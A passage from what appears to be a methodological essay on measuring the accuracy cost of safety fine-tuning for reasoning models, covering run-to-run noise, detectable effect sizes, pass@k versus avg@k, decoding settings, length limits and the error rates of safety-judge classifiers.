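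If new problems are free, it is always better to use a fixed number of answers on more problems than on more runs. Running AIME24 and AIME25 eight times each takes as many answers as running AIME24 sixteen times. The run error is about the same, but the variance from question sampling is half as large. But Zhou and colleagues point out that good problems are expensive because someone has to write and check them, and repeated runs become worthwhile once a problem costs more than a few model answers.

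### Why runs help more with a difference

Most of the error in measuring a safety tax on AIME24 comes from variation between runs, whereas most of the error in a single score comes from the choice of problems.

Suppose safety training changes the model's chance of solving problem i from pᵢ to qᵢ. With k runs of each model, the variance of the measured tax is

[Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k + mean of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/k]/n.

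Difficulty that the two models share cancels out, as in any paired comparison. If safety training reduced the chance of success on every problem by exactly ten points, Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) would be zero, and any thirty problems would give the same expected tax. Some question-sampling error remains because safety training may hurt performance more on geometry, say, than on algebra. The run terms do not cancel, because the randomness in one model's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's.

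Suppose a safety-trained version of the DeepSeek model has the same run-to-run spread of 4.8 points, and the effect of training varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each model is run once, the error in the difference is 4.8 × √2 = 6.8 points from run noise and 10/√30 = 1.8 points from the choice of problems. Run noise therefore accounts for 93% of the variance of the difference, compared with a third of the variance of one score.

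The 10-point figure is an assumption, but measurements by Wang suggest it is about right. On MATH500, the question part of the error in a difference between two models was typically less than half the run part. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the question part was about a sixth of the run part for two training runs that started from the same model, and a safety-trained model and its base model are also closely related. With a run-to-run spread of 5 points on thirty problems, ratios of a half and a sixth correspond to effects that vary between problems by about 19 and 6 points, and 10 falls between them.

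### The smallest drop a test will usually detect

The minimum detectable drop is the smallest true loss that an experiment would detect most of the time, conventionally 80%. If s is the run-to-run spread and both models have k runs, the difference between their averages on a fixed set of problems has a standard error of s√(2/k). To be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, the measured drop must be at least 1.96 standard errors. The true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so that 80% of experiments exceed the threshold. This gives

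minimum detectable drop = 2.80 × s × √(2/k), or about 4s/√k.

Miller gives a more general version that includes question-sampling error. The table applies both versions to AIME24 with a spread of 5 points. The last column assumes, as before, that the effect of safety training varies between problems by 10 points.

| Runs per model | Answers per model | Detectable drop on these thirty problems (points) | Detectable drop on problems of this kind (points) |
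|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 240 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 480 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 44 | 1,320 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 5.1 |

Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many runs, so the first few runs help most. Going from one run to four lowers the detectable drop from 20 points to 10, while going from 16 to 64 lowers it from 5 to 2.5. Four runs of each model would probably have been enough for Huang and colleagues to detect a true loss of ten points on AIME24 after SafeChain training, at least for these thirty problems. That is 120 answers per model, far fewer than the 500 that one pass over MATH500 requires. Detecting a loss of 3 points, or about one problem, would take 44 runs of each model.

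More runs can lower the values in the last column only so far. If the assumption about varying effects is right, no number of runs on AIME24 would be enough to reliably detect a general loss of mathematical ability smaller than about 5 points. Detecting a smaller tax requires more problems. GPQA Diamond has 198, and Miller's formula gives a minimum detectable loss of about 2 points there under the same assumption.

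The one-run row is optimistic because a researcher cannot estimate the spread from a single run and must take it from other work. The sign test does not need the spread, but it would detect a 20-point drop less than 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough for a useful estimate of how much of the error comes from runs and how much from questions.

The formula assumes that averaging k runs divides the spread by √k. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this. It reports avg@32 on AIME24 for three models, each measured with three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 points. Multiplying these by √32 gives single-run spreads of 4.0, 4.5 and 6.8 points, which match what other groups found from single runs.

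Ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, can detect drops of about 6 points but are too few to detect small safety taxes. In their comparisons, DeepScaleR, which another group trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 37.0% on AIME24, 8.3 points more than its base model. That gap is 3.2 standard errors, strong evidence of a real gain on those problems. Open-RS2, which has the same base model, averaged 31.3%. Its gain of 2.6 points is only 0.9 standard errors, so twenty runs in total were too few to show whether it improved.

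*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a project on the stability of reasoning models, chose thirty runs per configuration after a power analysis. It found that score distributions overlapped enough that comparing single runs could reverse a ranking. *Don't Pass@k* simulated two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on thirty questions, and the gap between them took 285 runs to reach 1.96 standard errors. With 285 runs, about half of such experiments would still fall short of that threshold, so detecting the gap 80% of the time would take around 580 runs.

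Most studies of the safety tax compare several safety-trained models with one base model, so an error in the base model's score affects every comparison. If that score is five points too high, every training method's tax will appear five points larger than it is. Extra runs of the base model are therefore especially valuable. With 16 runs of each safety-trained model, increasing the base model's runs from 16 to 64 lowers the detectable drop from 5.0 points to 3.9.

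### Two sets of five runs can disagree

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* that an average over five runs, which some developers report, is not reliable. They ran two Microsoft reasoning models and several competitors fifty times each on AIME25, with the same prompt and temperature. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and its single-run scores ranged from 30% to 70%. That range comes from a smoothed curve, which probably exaggerates it, since fifty runs with this standard deviation would typically span about 26 points.

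They warn that two averages of five runs for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. This is consistent with the formula. With a spread of 5.8 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 5.8 × √(2/5) = 3.7 points. About one pair in six will differ by at least 5 points, and about one in 150 by at least 10. If one average came from a safety-trained model whose performance had not dropped, about one experiment in eleven would still show a tax of at least 5 points.

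### Noise from fine-tuning again

These calculations apply to models that have already been trained. More test runs do not average out the differences between one fine-tuning run and the next, and those differences matter to a researcher who wants to know the safety tax of a training method, not just of one model.

Estimates of this noise vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the seed, which controlled the order of the data and the starting values of some weights. On 1,000 items with greedy decoding, scores varied between training runs about twice as much as the question-sampling error of ±3.4 points would suggest. By contrast, three training runs of the main method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Wang compared pairs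 of models that differed only in their training seed. On a test of factual questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, while on a test of sentence completion fewer did. None of these experiments involved safety training, so how much its results vary between runs remains an open question.

Even moderate variation between fine-tuning runs would matter. Suppose that repeating the same safety fine-tuning gives models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 64 test runs of the base model and 64 of one safety-trained model, the smallest detectable drop on AIME24 is then 8.8 points, compared with 2.5 points without this variation. If the researchers instead fine-tune four copies with different seeds and run each 16 times, they can detect a drop of 4.9 points with the same number of test answers. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning took only minutes,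 so training three more copies would have added little time.

### avg@k, pass@k and majority vote

Researchers who have many answers to each problem can summarize them with pass@k or a majority vote as well as avg@k. pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, and a majority vote counts it as solved if the most common answer is right. A model can show a safety tax on one of these measures but not on another.

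In an invented example, a test has four problems, and safety training makes the model less reliable on the three it can solve. On problem 3, the model now gives the same wrong answer half the time. Its other wrong answers are scattered.

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem 3 | 60% | 20% |
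| Chance of solving problem 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Expected avg@64 | 60% | 40% |
| Expected pass@64 | 75% | 75% |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 75% | 50% |

The tax is 20 points by avg@64, zero by pass@64 and 25 points by majority vote. All three figures are correct, but they matter to different users. Someone who asks once and relies on the answer loses 20 points of accuracy. Someone who can generate 64 answers and check each one, for example with a proof checker, loses only computing time.

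Avg@k and pass@k can even move in opposite directions. Wang gives an example in which one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. If safety training turned the first model into the second, avg@k would rise from 10% to 50%, while pass@k for a large k would fall from 100% to 50%.

Something similar happens with real models, although the known examples come from training for reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with its base model on AIME24 and found that accuracy rose by 9.0 points for a single attempt but pass@10 rose by only 0.2. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. For another model, II-Thought, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.5 points and pass@10 fell by 3.6, though changes of this size could be noise.

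pass@k is a poor choice for the main measure of a safety tax, because it can hide a large loss of accuracy, as in the table. It also tends to be noisier. *Don't Pass@k* compared how many runs different measures needed before the ranking of eleven models stopped changing. On two mathematics competitions from 2025, avg@k needed about 44 and 27 runs on average, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. Part of the trouble is that researchers often generate only k answers to estimate pass@k, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, note. Each problem then counts as simply solved or unsolved. With more than k answers, they can calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include a correct one, which is a steadier estimate.

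Pass@k can help explain a tax when used alongside avg@k. If avg@k falls and pass@k holds steady, the model can still find the solutions but finds them less often. If both fall, it may have lost the ability to solve some problems, or it may consistently refuse them or stop thinking too early. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, recommends reporting avg@k over several seeds with a confidence interval, and tracking pass@k to detect any loss of variety in the model's answers.

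Liu and colleagues proposed G-Pass@k to measure how consistently a model succeeds. It counts a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of k attempts is right. On a 45-problem AIME test, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model scored 77.0% when at least half of 16 attempts had to be right, and 31.3% when all of them did. Safety training that made this model slightly less reliable could therefore sharply lower the second score while barely changing the first.

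Pass@k is also less informative when a test has few possible answers per question. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. GPQA Diamond has four choices per question, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time, and a model that had lost all its scientific knowledge could still get a nearly perfect pass@16.

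## How temperature and length limits change the measured tax

Averaging over more runs reduces random error, but it can't remove error caused by settings that all the runs share. A setting distorts the measured safety tax when it affects the base model and the safety-trained model differently. If it lowers both models' scores by five points, the difference between them stays the same, but if it lowered only the base model's score, by ten points, it would hide a ten-point tax.

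### How temperature and top-p affect the choice of tokens

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z. At temperature T, it chooses token i with probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At a temperature of 1, the model samples each token from the probabilities it learned in training. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

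A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least p, and samples only from those.

The table shows how temperature changes the probabilities (in percent) of five candidate tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at temperature 1, which come from one point in a model's response.

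| Token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 49.8 | 54.7 | 100 |
| have | 43.9 | 44.4 | 0 |
| need | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 'm | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 've | 0.5 | <0.1 | 0 |

At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 would leave the first three tokens, and a top-p of 0.9 only the first two.

### Why one greedy score is still one draw

A model can give different responses to the same question even with greedy decoding, though many researchers run a greedy test only once because the method seems to remove all randomness. Yuan and colleagues compared two greedy responses by the same model to the same question. At one point in one of them, the probabilities were 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know". The model chose "have", and the two responses diverged from there.

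The cause was rounding. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many problems they process at once. Reasoning models often have two leading tokens that are almost tied, so a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Over thousands of tokens, one such change can lead to a different solution.

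Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups, using a common 16-bit number format. The standard deviation of AIME24 accuracy across the set-ups was 9.2 points for R1-7B, 4.6 for R1-8B, and below 2 for two ordinary models, which write much shorter responses. When Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled from R1-7B with ten seeds, the standard deviation was 6.3 points, so greedy decoding did not visibly make this model's scores more stable.

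Users of commercial models have even less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a provider's servers handle many users' requests together, and that the batch size can change the arithmetic. It cites tests in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by ten points or more between repeated runs.

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights by far more than a rounding error, so it can change a long chain of thought even if the model's ability stays the same. A researcher who compares one greedy score from before training with one from after has a single draw from each model. If R1-7B's greedy scores vary as much as Yuan and colleagues found, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 12.9 points.

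With 32-bit arithmetic, the AIME24 scores were identical on all twelve set-ups. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic to anyone who relies on a single greedy run, and otherwise advise sampling with several runs. Sampling is better for measuring a safety tax because a greedy run follows only one path per problem. More precise arithmetic makes the greedy score repeatable, but repeating the test still doesn't show how much the score might have differed.

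*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned R1-7B and R1-8B on the same 40,000 SafeChain examples as Jiang and colleagues. Both studies used greedy decoding, but their AIME24 results differed. After fine-tuning, R1-7B solved two fewer problems in Jiang and colleagues' tests and eight fewer in the 2026 paper's tests. R1-8B solved eight more in Jiang and colleagues' tests and two fewer in the 2026 paper's. Differences in training and length limits may explain part of this, but single greedy scores are not enough to determine how much is due to chance.

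### What happens when only the settings change

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. They then tried eleven values of top-p at a temperature of 0.8. A single model's average accuracy varied by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 points with top-p. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Higher top-p values generally raised accuracy without making scores less stable.

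Some of this variation is noise that remained after averaging. On AIME24, scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. Even if the setting had no effect, eleven such averages would typically span about 5 points, and the widest span among nine models would be about 7. The 15-point effect of temperature is therefore probably real, but the 8-point effect of top-p is hard to distinguish from chance.

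Low temperatures may hurt accuracy because they cause loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it runs out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on AIME problems and found that all of them looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and models trained on another model's responses looped far more than that model did. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses.

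Safety fine-tuning could make repetition loops more or less common. With greedy decoding, this would look like a loss or gain of mathematical ability, although a higher temperature might remove most of the difference.

Hardware may matter less than the differences in scores between machines suggest. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME24 scores varied by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for R1-7B. If each score is an average of ten runs, as in most of their tests, chance alone would give a range of about 5 points. Rounding differences between machines should also act much like a new random seed and not favor either model. Testing both models on the same machine is still an easy precaution.

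Evaluation software is a greater worry because it can consistently favor one model. Frameworks differ in their prompts and in their rules for finding the answer in a response. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two frameworks on AIME24. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Over three runs with each framework, the s1.1-7B scores amount to 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance.

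Changes in format can cause a larger, more systematic error. If safety training changes how a model presents its answers, scoring software written for the old format will mark correct answers wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend checking whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent instead of requiring identical text. They also found that models trained to follow instructions do worse without their chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message.

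### Three scores for the same base model

Published scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, before any safety training, differ by far more than chance would explain.

| Source | AIME24 (%) | MATH500 (%) | Temperature | Length limit (tokens) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues | 6.7 | 44.6 | 0 | 8,000 for AIME24, 6,000 for MATH500 | 1 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 28.7 | 84.9 | Tuned for the model | 32,768 | 10 for AIME24, 3 for MATH500 |
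| Sun and colleagues | 30.0 | 79.8 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The second and third AIME24 scores are less than one problem apart. The first is 22 points below the second, or 4.6 times the run-to-run spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for this model. Because In and colleagues used greedy decoding and also allowed only a quarter as many tokens, the gap may not be due to greedy decoding alone.

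They set these limits to save money and wrote that a model's ability is usually clear within them. That seems doubtful for this model, whose MATH500 score was 40 points below what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The gap for R1-7B was 9.5 points.

Another of their results suggests that the length limit matters. At a temperature of 1.0, R1-7B solved 53.3% of AIME24 problems at least once in three attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 52.3% for single attempts, and three attempts should normally solve noticeably more problems than one. If the 8,000-token limit also applied to the three attempts, it may have cut off some solutions, though the high temperature may also have lowered the score.

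Greedy decoding could still explain much of the gap for the smaller model, since small models loop more. A looping response will use up any token limit, so raising the limit would not help. Testing greedy decoding with 32,768 tokens and sampling with 8,000 would separate the effect of the decoding method from that of the token limit.

These low starting scores also affect the tax. STAR-1 is a dataset of about 1,000 safety examples whose chains of thought refer to written policies. The STAR-1 version of the 1.5B model scored 6.6 points higher on MATH500 than the base model in tests by In and colleagues, a gain of about two standard errors, but 1.2 points lower in tests by Sun and colleagues. STAR-1 may have produced the gain by making the model loop less or answer sooner, which would help most under a tight limit.

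A low starting score can also leave less room for a measured drop. In and colleagues found that DirectRefusal lowered R1-7B's MATH500 score from 84.6% to 75.4%, but the 1.5B model's score went from 44.6% to 45.2%. The smaller model may have been less vulnerable, or its base score may already have excluded the long solutions that safety training would have damaged.

### How a length limit can hide or inflate a tax

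A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer normally counts as wrong. Let u₀ be the share of problems that the base model would have solved with more tokens but did not finish, and u₁ the same share for the safety-trained model. Then

measured tax = tax without a limit − u₀ + u₁.

The length limit does not change the tax if both models lose the same number of correct answers because of it. In the invented example below, accuracy without a limit falls from 60% to 50%, so the tax should be 10 points.

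| | u₀ (points) | u₁ (points) | Measured accuracy | Measured tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models lose equally | 5 | 5 | 55% → 45% | 10 |
| The base model loses more | 15 | 3 | 45% → 47% | −2 |
| The safety-trained model loses more | 3 | 15 | 57% → 35% | 22 |

Training on very short chains of thought, as in DirectRefusal, may shorten a model's responses and hide part of the safety tax. Training on long safety deliberations could lengthen responses and exaggerate the tax. Researchers need to measure response length on the reasoning test itself, because a model may refuse harmful requests briefly but still write at length about mathematics.

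Evaluators can bound the error by counting the responses that reached the limit. Suppose that in the second row of the table, 20% of the base model's responses and 5% of the safety-trained model's did so. If all the base model's unfinished responses would have been right and all the other model's wrong, the tax would be −2 + 20 = 18 points. In the reverse case, it would be −2 − 5 = −7 points. This range is too wide to tell whether there is a tax. Rerunning only the unfinished responses with a higher limit would narrow it.

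Some unfinished responses would have been wrong anyway. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well within the limit. Rounding can also change the length of a response. When Yuan and colleagues tested R1-7B with greedy decoding, the length of its response to the same AIME24 problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across hardware set-ups. Whether a response fits within 8,000 tokens may therefore depend on the machine.

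### A 5,000-token test of s1.1-7B

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 5,000 tokens for thinking and final answers. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B on three safety datasets (DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, whose chains of thought include an assessment of whether a request is harmful). They then had the model rephrase each dataset in its own words and trained it again on the results. They expected training text closer to the model's own writing to do less damage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

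| Model | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary model) | 23.7 | 19.2 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 40.2 |
| Base model (s1.1-7B) | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| + DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| + STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 |
| + R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| + DirectRefusal, rephrased | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 |
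| + STAR-1, rephrased | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 |
| + R1-ACT, rephrased | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 |

The original datasets produced average taxes of 39.3, 17.1 and 36.7 points. Rephrasing reduced them to 9.1, 13.7 and 15.5.

The MMLU-Pro scores look wrong even before safety training. On this test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, s1.1-7B scored half as high as the ordinary model it was trained from. Reasoning training on 1,000 examples is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. The length limit is an obvious possible cause, since a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on a question that an ordinary model answers in a few sentences.

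But the limit seems to have done little harm on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave s1.1-7B up to 32,768 tokens and measured 80.8%, almost the same as the 81.4% here. For the ordinary model, Xie and colleagues report 19.2% on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1%. That model's responses normally fit within a 5,000-token limit, so the prompt or the way the software extracted answers probably accounts for much of this gap.

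Two of the safety-trained models also scored below chance on MMLU-Pro. Most questions have ten options, so a model that knew nothing but always chose an option would score about 10%. The R1-ACT model scored 4.3%, and the model trained on rephrased STAR-1 data scored 7.6%. Many of their responses must have lacked a usable answer, whether because the model ran out of tokens, refused, or used a format the software could not read.

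The measured MMLU-Pro tax of 17.2 points for DirectRefusal could therefore be too small or too large. If the base model can score 57% and the safety-trained model only 11.5%, the true tax would be about 46 points. If the safety-trained model could solve many of the questions but failed to present its answers, the true tax could be close to zero.

Truncation is probably not the main cause of the 71-point drop on MATH500 after DirectRefusal. The base model's score agrees with the long-limit test, and a model that has learned to think in one sentence is unlikely to run out of tokens unless it loops. Rephrasing could have helped by reducing brief thinking, needless refusals or changes in answer format, so the improvement does not by itself show that the model kept more of its reasoning ability.

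Xie and colleagues also tested s1.1-32B, the larger model that Huang and colleagues had used. The two teams' base-model scores were within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond and MATH500, but on AIME24 Xie's team measured 26.7% and Huang's team 40.0%. A short limit would be expected to lower scores most on the hardest test, though a gap of four problems could also be chance. After DirectRefusal training, the AIME24 tax was 6.7 points in the newer study and 26.7 in the older one. The short limit may have hidden some of the loss by lowering the base score. It cannot explain why the safety-trained model scored much higher on MATH500 in the newer study, at 74.4% against 48.8%, so the training itself probably had different effects.

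### One shared temperature or the best one for each model

Researchers disagree about whether to test every model at the same temperature. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and keeping them fixed across tests. They argue that a shared setting can unfairly favor some models. Abdin and colleagues used one temperature for every model in their fifty-run comparison.

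The choice of temperature could change the conclusion about a safety tax. Training on several passes over nearly identical refusals may concentrate a model's next-token probabilities, so that it needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety as before. In this invented example, the base model does best at 0.6 and the safety-trained model at 1.0.

| Temperature | Base model | Safety-trained model | Tax (points) |
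|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 26% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| 1.0 | 46% | 48% | −2 |
| Best for each model | 50% | 48% | 2 |

A developer who replaces the base model will lose 8 points by leaving the temperature at 0.6, but only 2 after adjusting it. The shared setting measures the loss from changing only the model, and the tuned setting measures how much of that loss remains.

Tuning also introduces a bias, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If eleven temperatures are equally good and the run-to-run spread is 5 points, the best of eleven single runs will be about 8 points above the true accuracy on average. With ten runs at each temperature, the excess is about 2.5 points. The bias roughly cancels if researchers tune both models in the same way. Tuning only the safety-trained model can hide a real tax, and tuning only the base model can make a tax appear where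 none exists. Choosing temperatures on AIME25 and reporting results on AIME24 would avoid this bias.

A shared temperature is the better default because a safety tax compares two models under the same settings. Scores at each model's best temperature are also useful, since they show whether adjusting the temperature would recover the loss. Researchers should measure safety at those temperatures too, because temperature can affect how often a model refuses.

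With some commercial reasoning models, neither approach is possible because the provider fixes the temperature. For this reason, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) left the temperature setting alone in *GIM*, a test of 820 reasoning problems, and averaged over five attempts at each problem. Users can often still choose how much the model thinks. In several model families, moving from the lowest thinking level to the highest changed the score by at least as much as switching to a neighboring family. A comparison of a commercial model before and after safety training therefore needs to use the same thinking level for both versions.

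Patel and colleagues also attributed empty and truncated responses to technical failures, so they treated them as missing instead of wrong. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 failed this way 2.3% of the time at its highest thinking level. That level scored lower than the next level down when the failures were counted as wrong, and higher when they were left out. Leaving out failures is reasonable when a connection drops, but it would be misleading if safety training had made a model loop until it ran out of tokens, because those failures would be part of the tax.

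## How the choice of safety judge changes the result

A safety tax is the accuracy a model loses in exchange for a gain in safety, so its size means little unless we also know the size of the gain. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, SafeChain training lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and the harmful-response rate by 29.6 points, a loss of about a quarter of a point of accuracy for each point of safety gained. With DirectRefusal, the loss was about half a point. Accuracy is scored against an answer key, but the gain in safety is measured by a safety judge. If the judge detected only half of the improvement, both ratios would double without any change in the models.

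### The main kinds of judge

Refusal-string matching is the simplest method. A program searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the response as safe if it finds one. It ignores everything else, so it counts a harmful answer that opens with an apology as safe and a refusal in unusual words as unsafe.

Trained classifiers take the request and the response and return a label. Meta's Llama Guard series labels text safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harm categories. The HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the same purpose. The third common choice is beaver-dam-7b, the BeaverTails moderation model that Huang and colleagues used. Some researchers also use OpenAI's moderation service as a judge.

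A general language model can also judge responses if given a written rubric. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) used one with three labels: refuse, partial (a hedged answer with warnings) and comply. Some researchers take a majority vote among several such judges. Rubric judges handle unusual cases better than a phrase search, but they still make mistakes. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), one judge model disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and another on 23–41%, depending on the language, and they were usually too lenient. The judges sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the annotators counted as a failure. These tasks involved agents with tools, which are harder to judge than a chat response.

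### Chain of thought or final answer

Researchers can give any of these judges the chain of thought, the final answer or both. Phrase matching is especially risky on a chain of thought. The stock refusal in the DirectRefusal model's thinking, for example, could make a response count as safe whatever follows it.

Developers trained most safety classifiers on requests and final answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on 5,000 responses from reasoning models. Their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts they caught with the share of their alarms that were correct, averaged 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on chains of thought.

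The version of a classifier also matters. On final answers, the first Llama Guard scored 34.7%, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 66.0%, and Llama Guard 4 scored 62.9%. All three mostly missed harm, whereas Llama Guard 2 mostly raised false alarms. Wu and colleagues took their correct labels mainly from a vote of three large language models, so some of these errors may be disagreements between models rather than actual mistakes. Still, a report that names Llama Guard as the judge is incomplete without the version number.

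Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard to label the thoughts and answers of DeepSeek's R1 models separately. The table gives the percentage of each that Llama-Guard labeled harmful. WildJailbreak is a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests.

| Text that counts | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 36.5 | 43.0 |
| Chain of thought only | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| Either one | 58.9 | 51.1 |

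If safety training eliminated all of this harm, the gain on StrongReject would be 36.5 points by the first rule and 58.9 by the last. The first rule suits a product that hides the chain of thought, and the last suits an open model whose users can read it.

### Four judges against human labels

Jiang and colleagues chose Llama-Guard after comparing four judges with human labels. They gave 60 StrongReject requests to six reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and labeled the 360 responses safe, unsafe or unsure. They then dropped the unsure ones, which left 272.

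The last two columns give the number of errors of each kind that each judge made, reconstructed from the published scores. With 128 harmful responses and 144 safe ones, only one set of counts reproduces the accuracy, F1 score and correlation of all four judges. The scores would also fit 144 harmful responses and 128 safe ones, but Llama-Guard would then have flagged 170 of these 272 responses, and its rates for the same models and requests imply that it flagged only about 131 of all 360.

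| Judge | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Correlation with human labels | Harmful responses caught (of 128) | False alarms (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-string matching | 70.2 | 59.3 | 0.429 | 59 | 12 |
| OpenAI moderation | 80.5 | 78.2 | 0.610 | 95 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.9 | 74.8 | 0.656 | 77 | 1 |
| Llama-Guard | 88.2 | 86.1 | 0.776 | 99 | 3 |

The OpenAI service and the HarmBench classifier have almost the same accuracy but make different errors. The HarmBench classifier hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed 40% of the harmful responses. Llama-Guard, the best of the four, missed 23%.

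Dropping the responses people were unsure about probably raised the measured accuracy of all four judges, since responses that are hard for people to judge are likely to be hard for a classifier too. If Llama-Guard had been right on half of the 88 dropped responses, its accuracy would have been 79%. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of responses, because the six models answered the same 60 requests.

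Error rates measured on one set of responses may not hold on another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested several classifiers on 100 responses from a standard collection, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 22% of the safe ones, whereas on the reasoning models' responses it missed 40% and wrongly flagged 1%.

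### How a judge's errors shift the rate

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a judge labels harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it labels harmful. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and a model gives 50 harmful responses to 1,000 requests. The judge catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. It therefore reports 140 harmful responses, or 14%, when the true rate is 5%. In general,

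observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

If the same model had a true rate of 50% before safety training, the judge would have reported 45% + 5% = 50%, which is correct by coincidence. A true fall from 50% to 5% would therefore appear as a fall from 50% to 14%. Training would have cut harmful responses by nine tenths, but the published figures would show a cut of less than three quarters. A model that never gave a harmful response would still score 10%.

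Subtracting the "after" rate from the "before" rate gives a simpler relation:

observed fall = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true fall.

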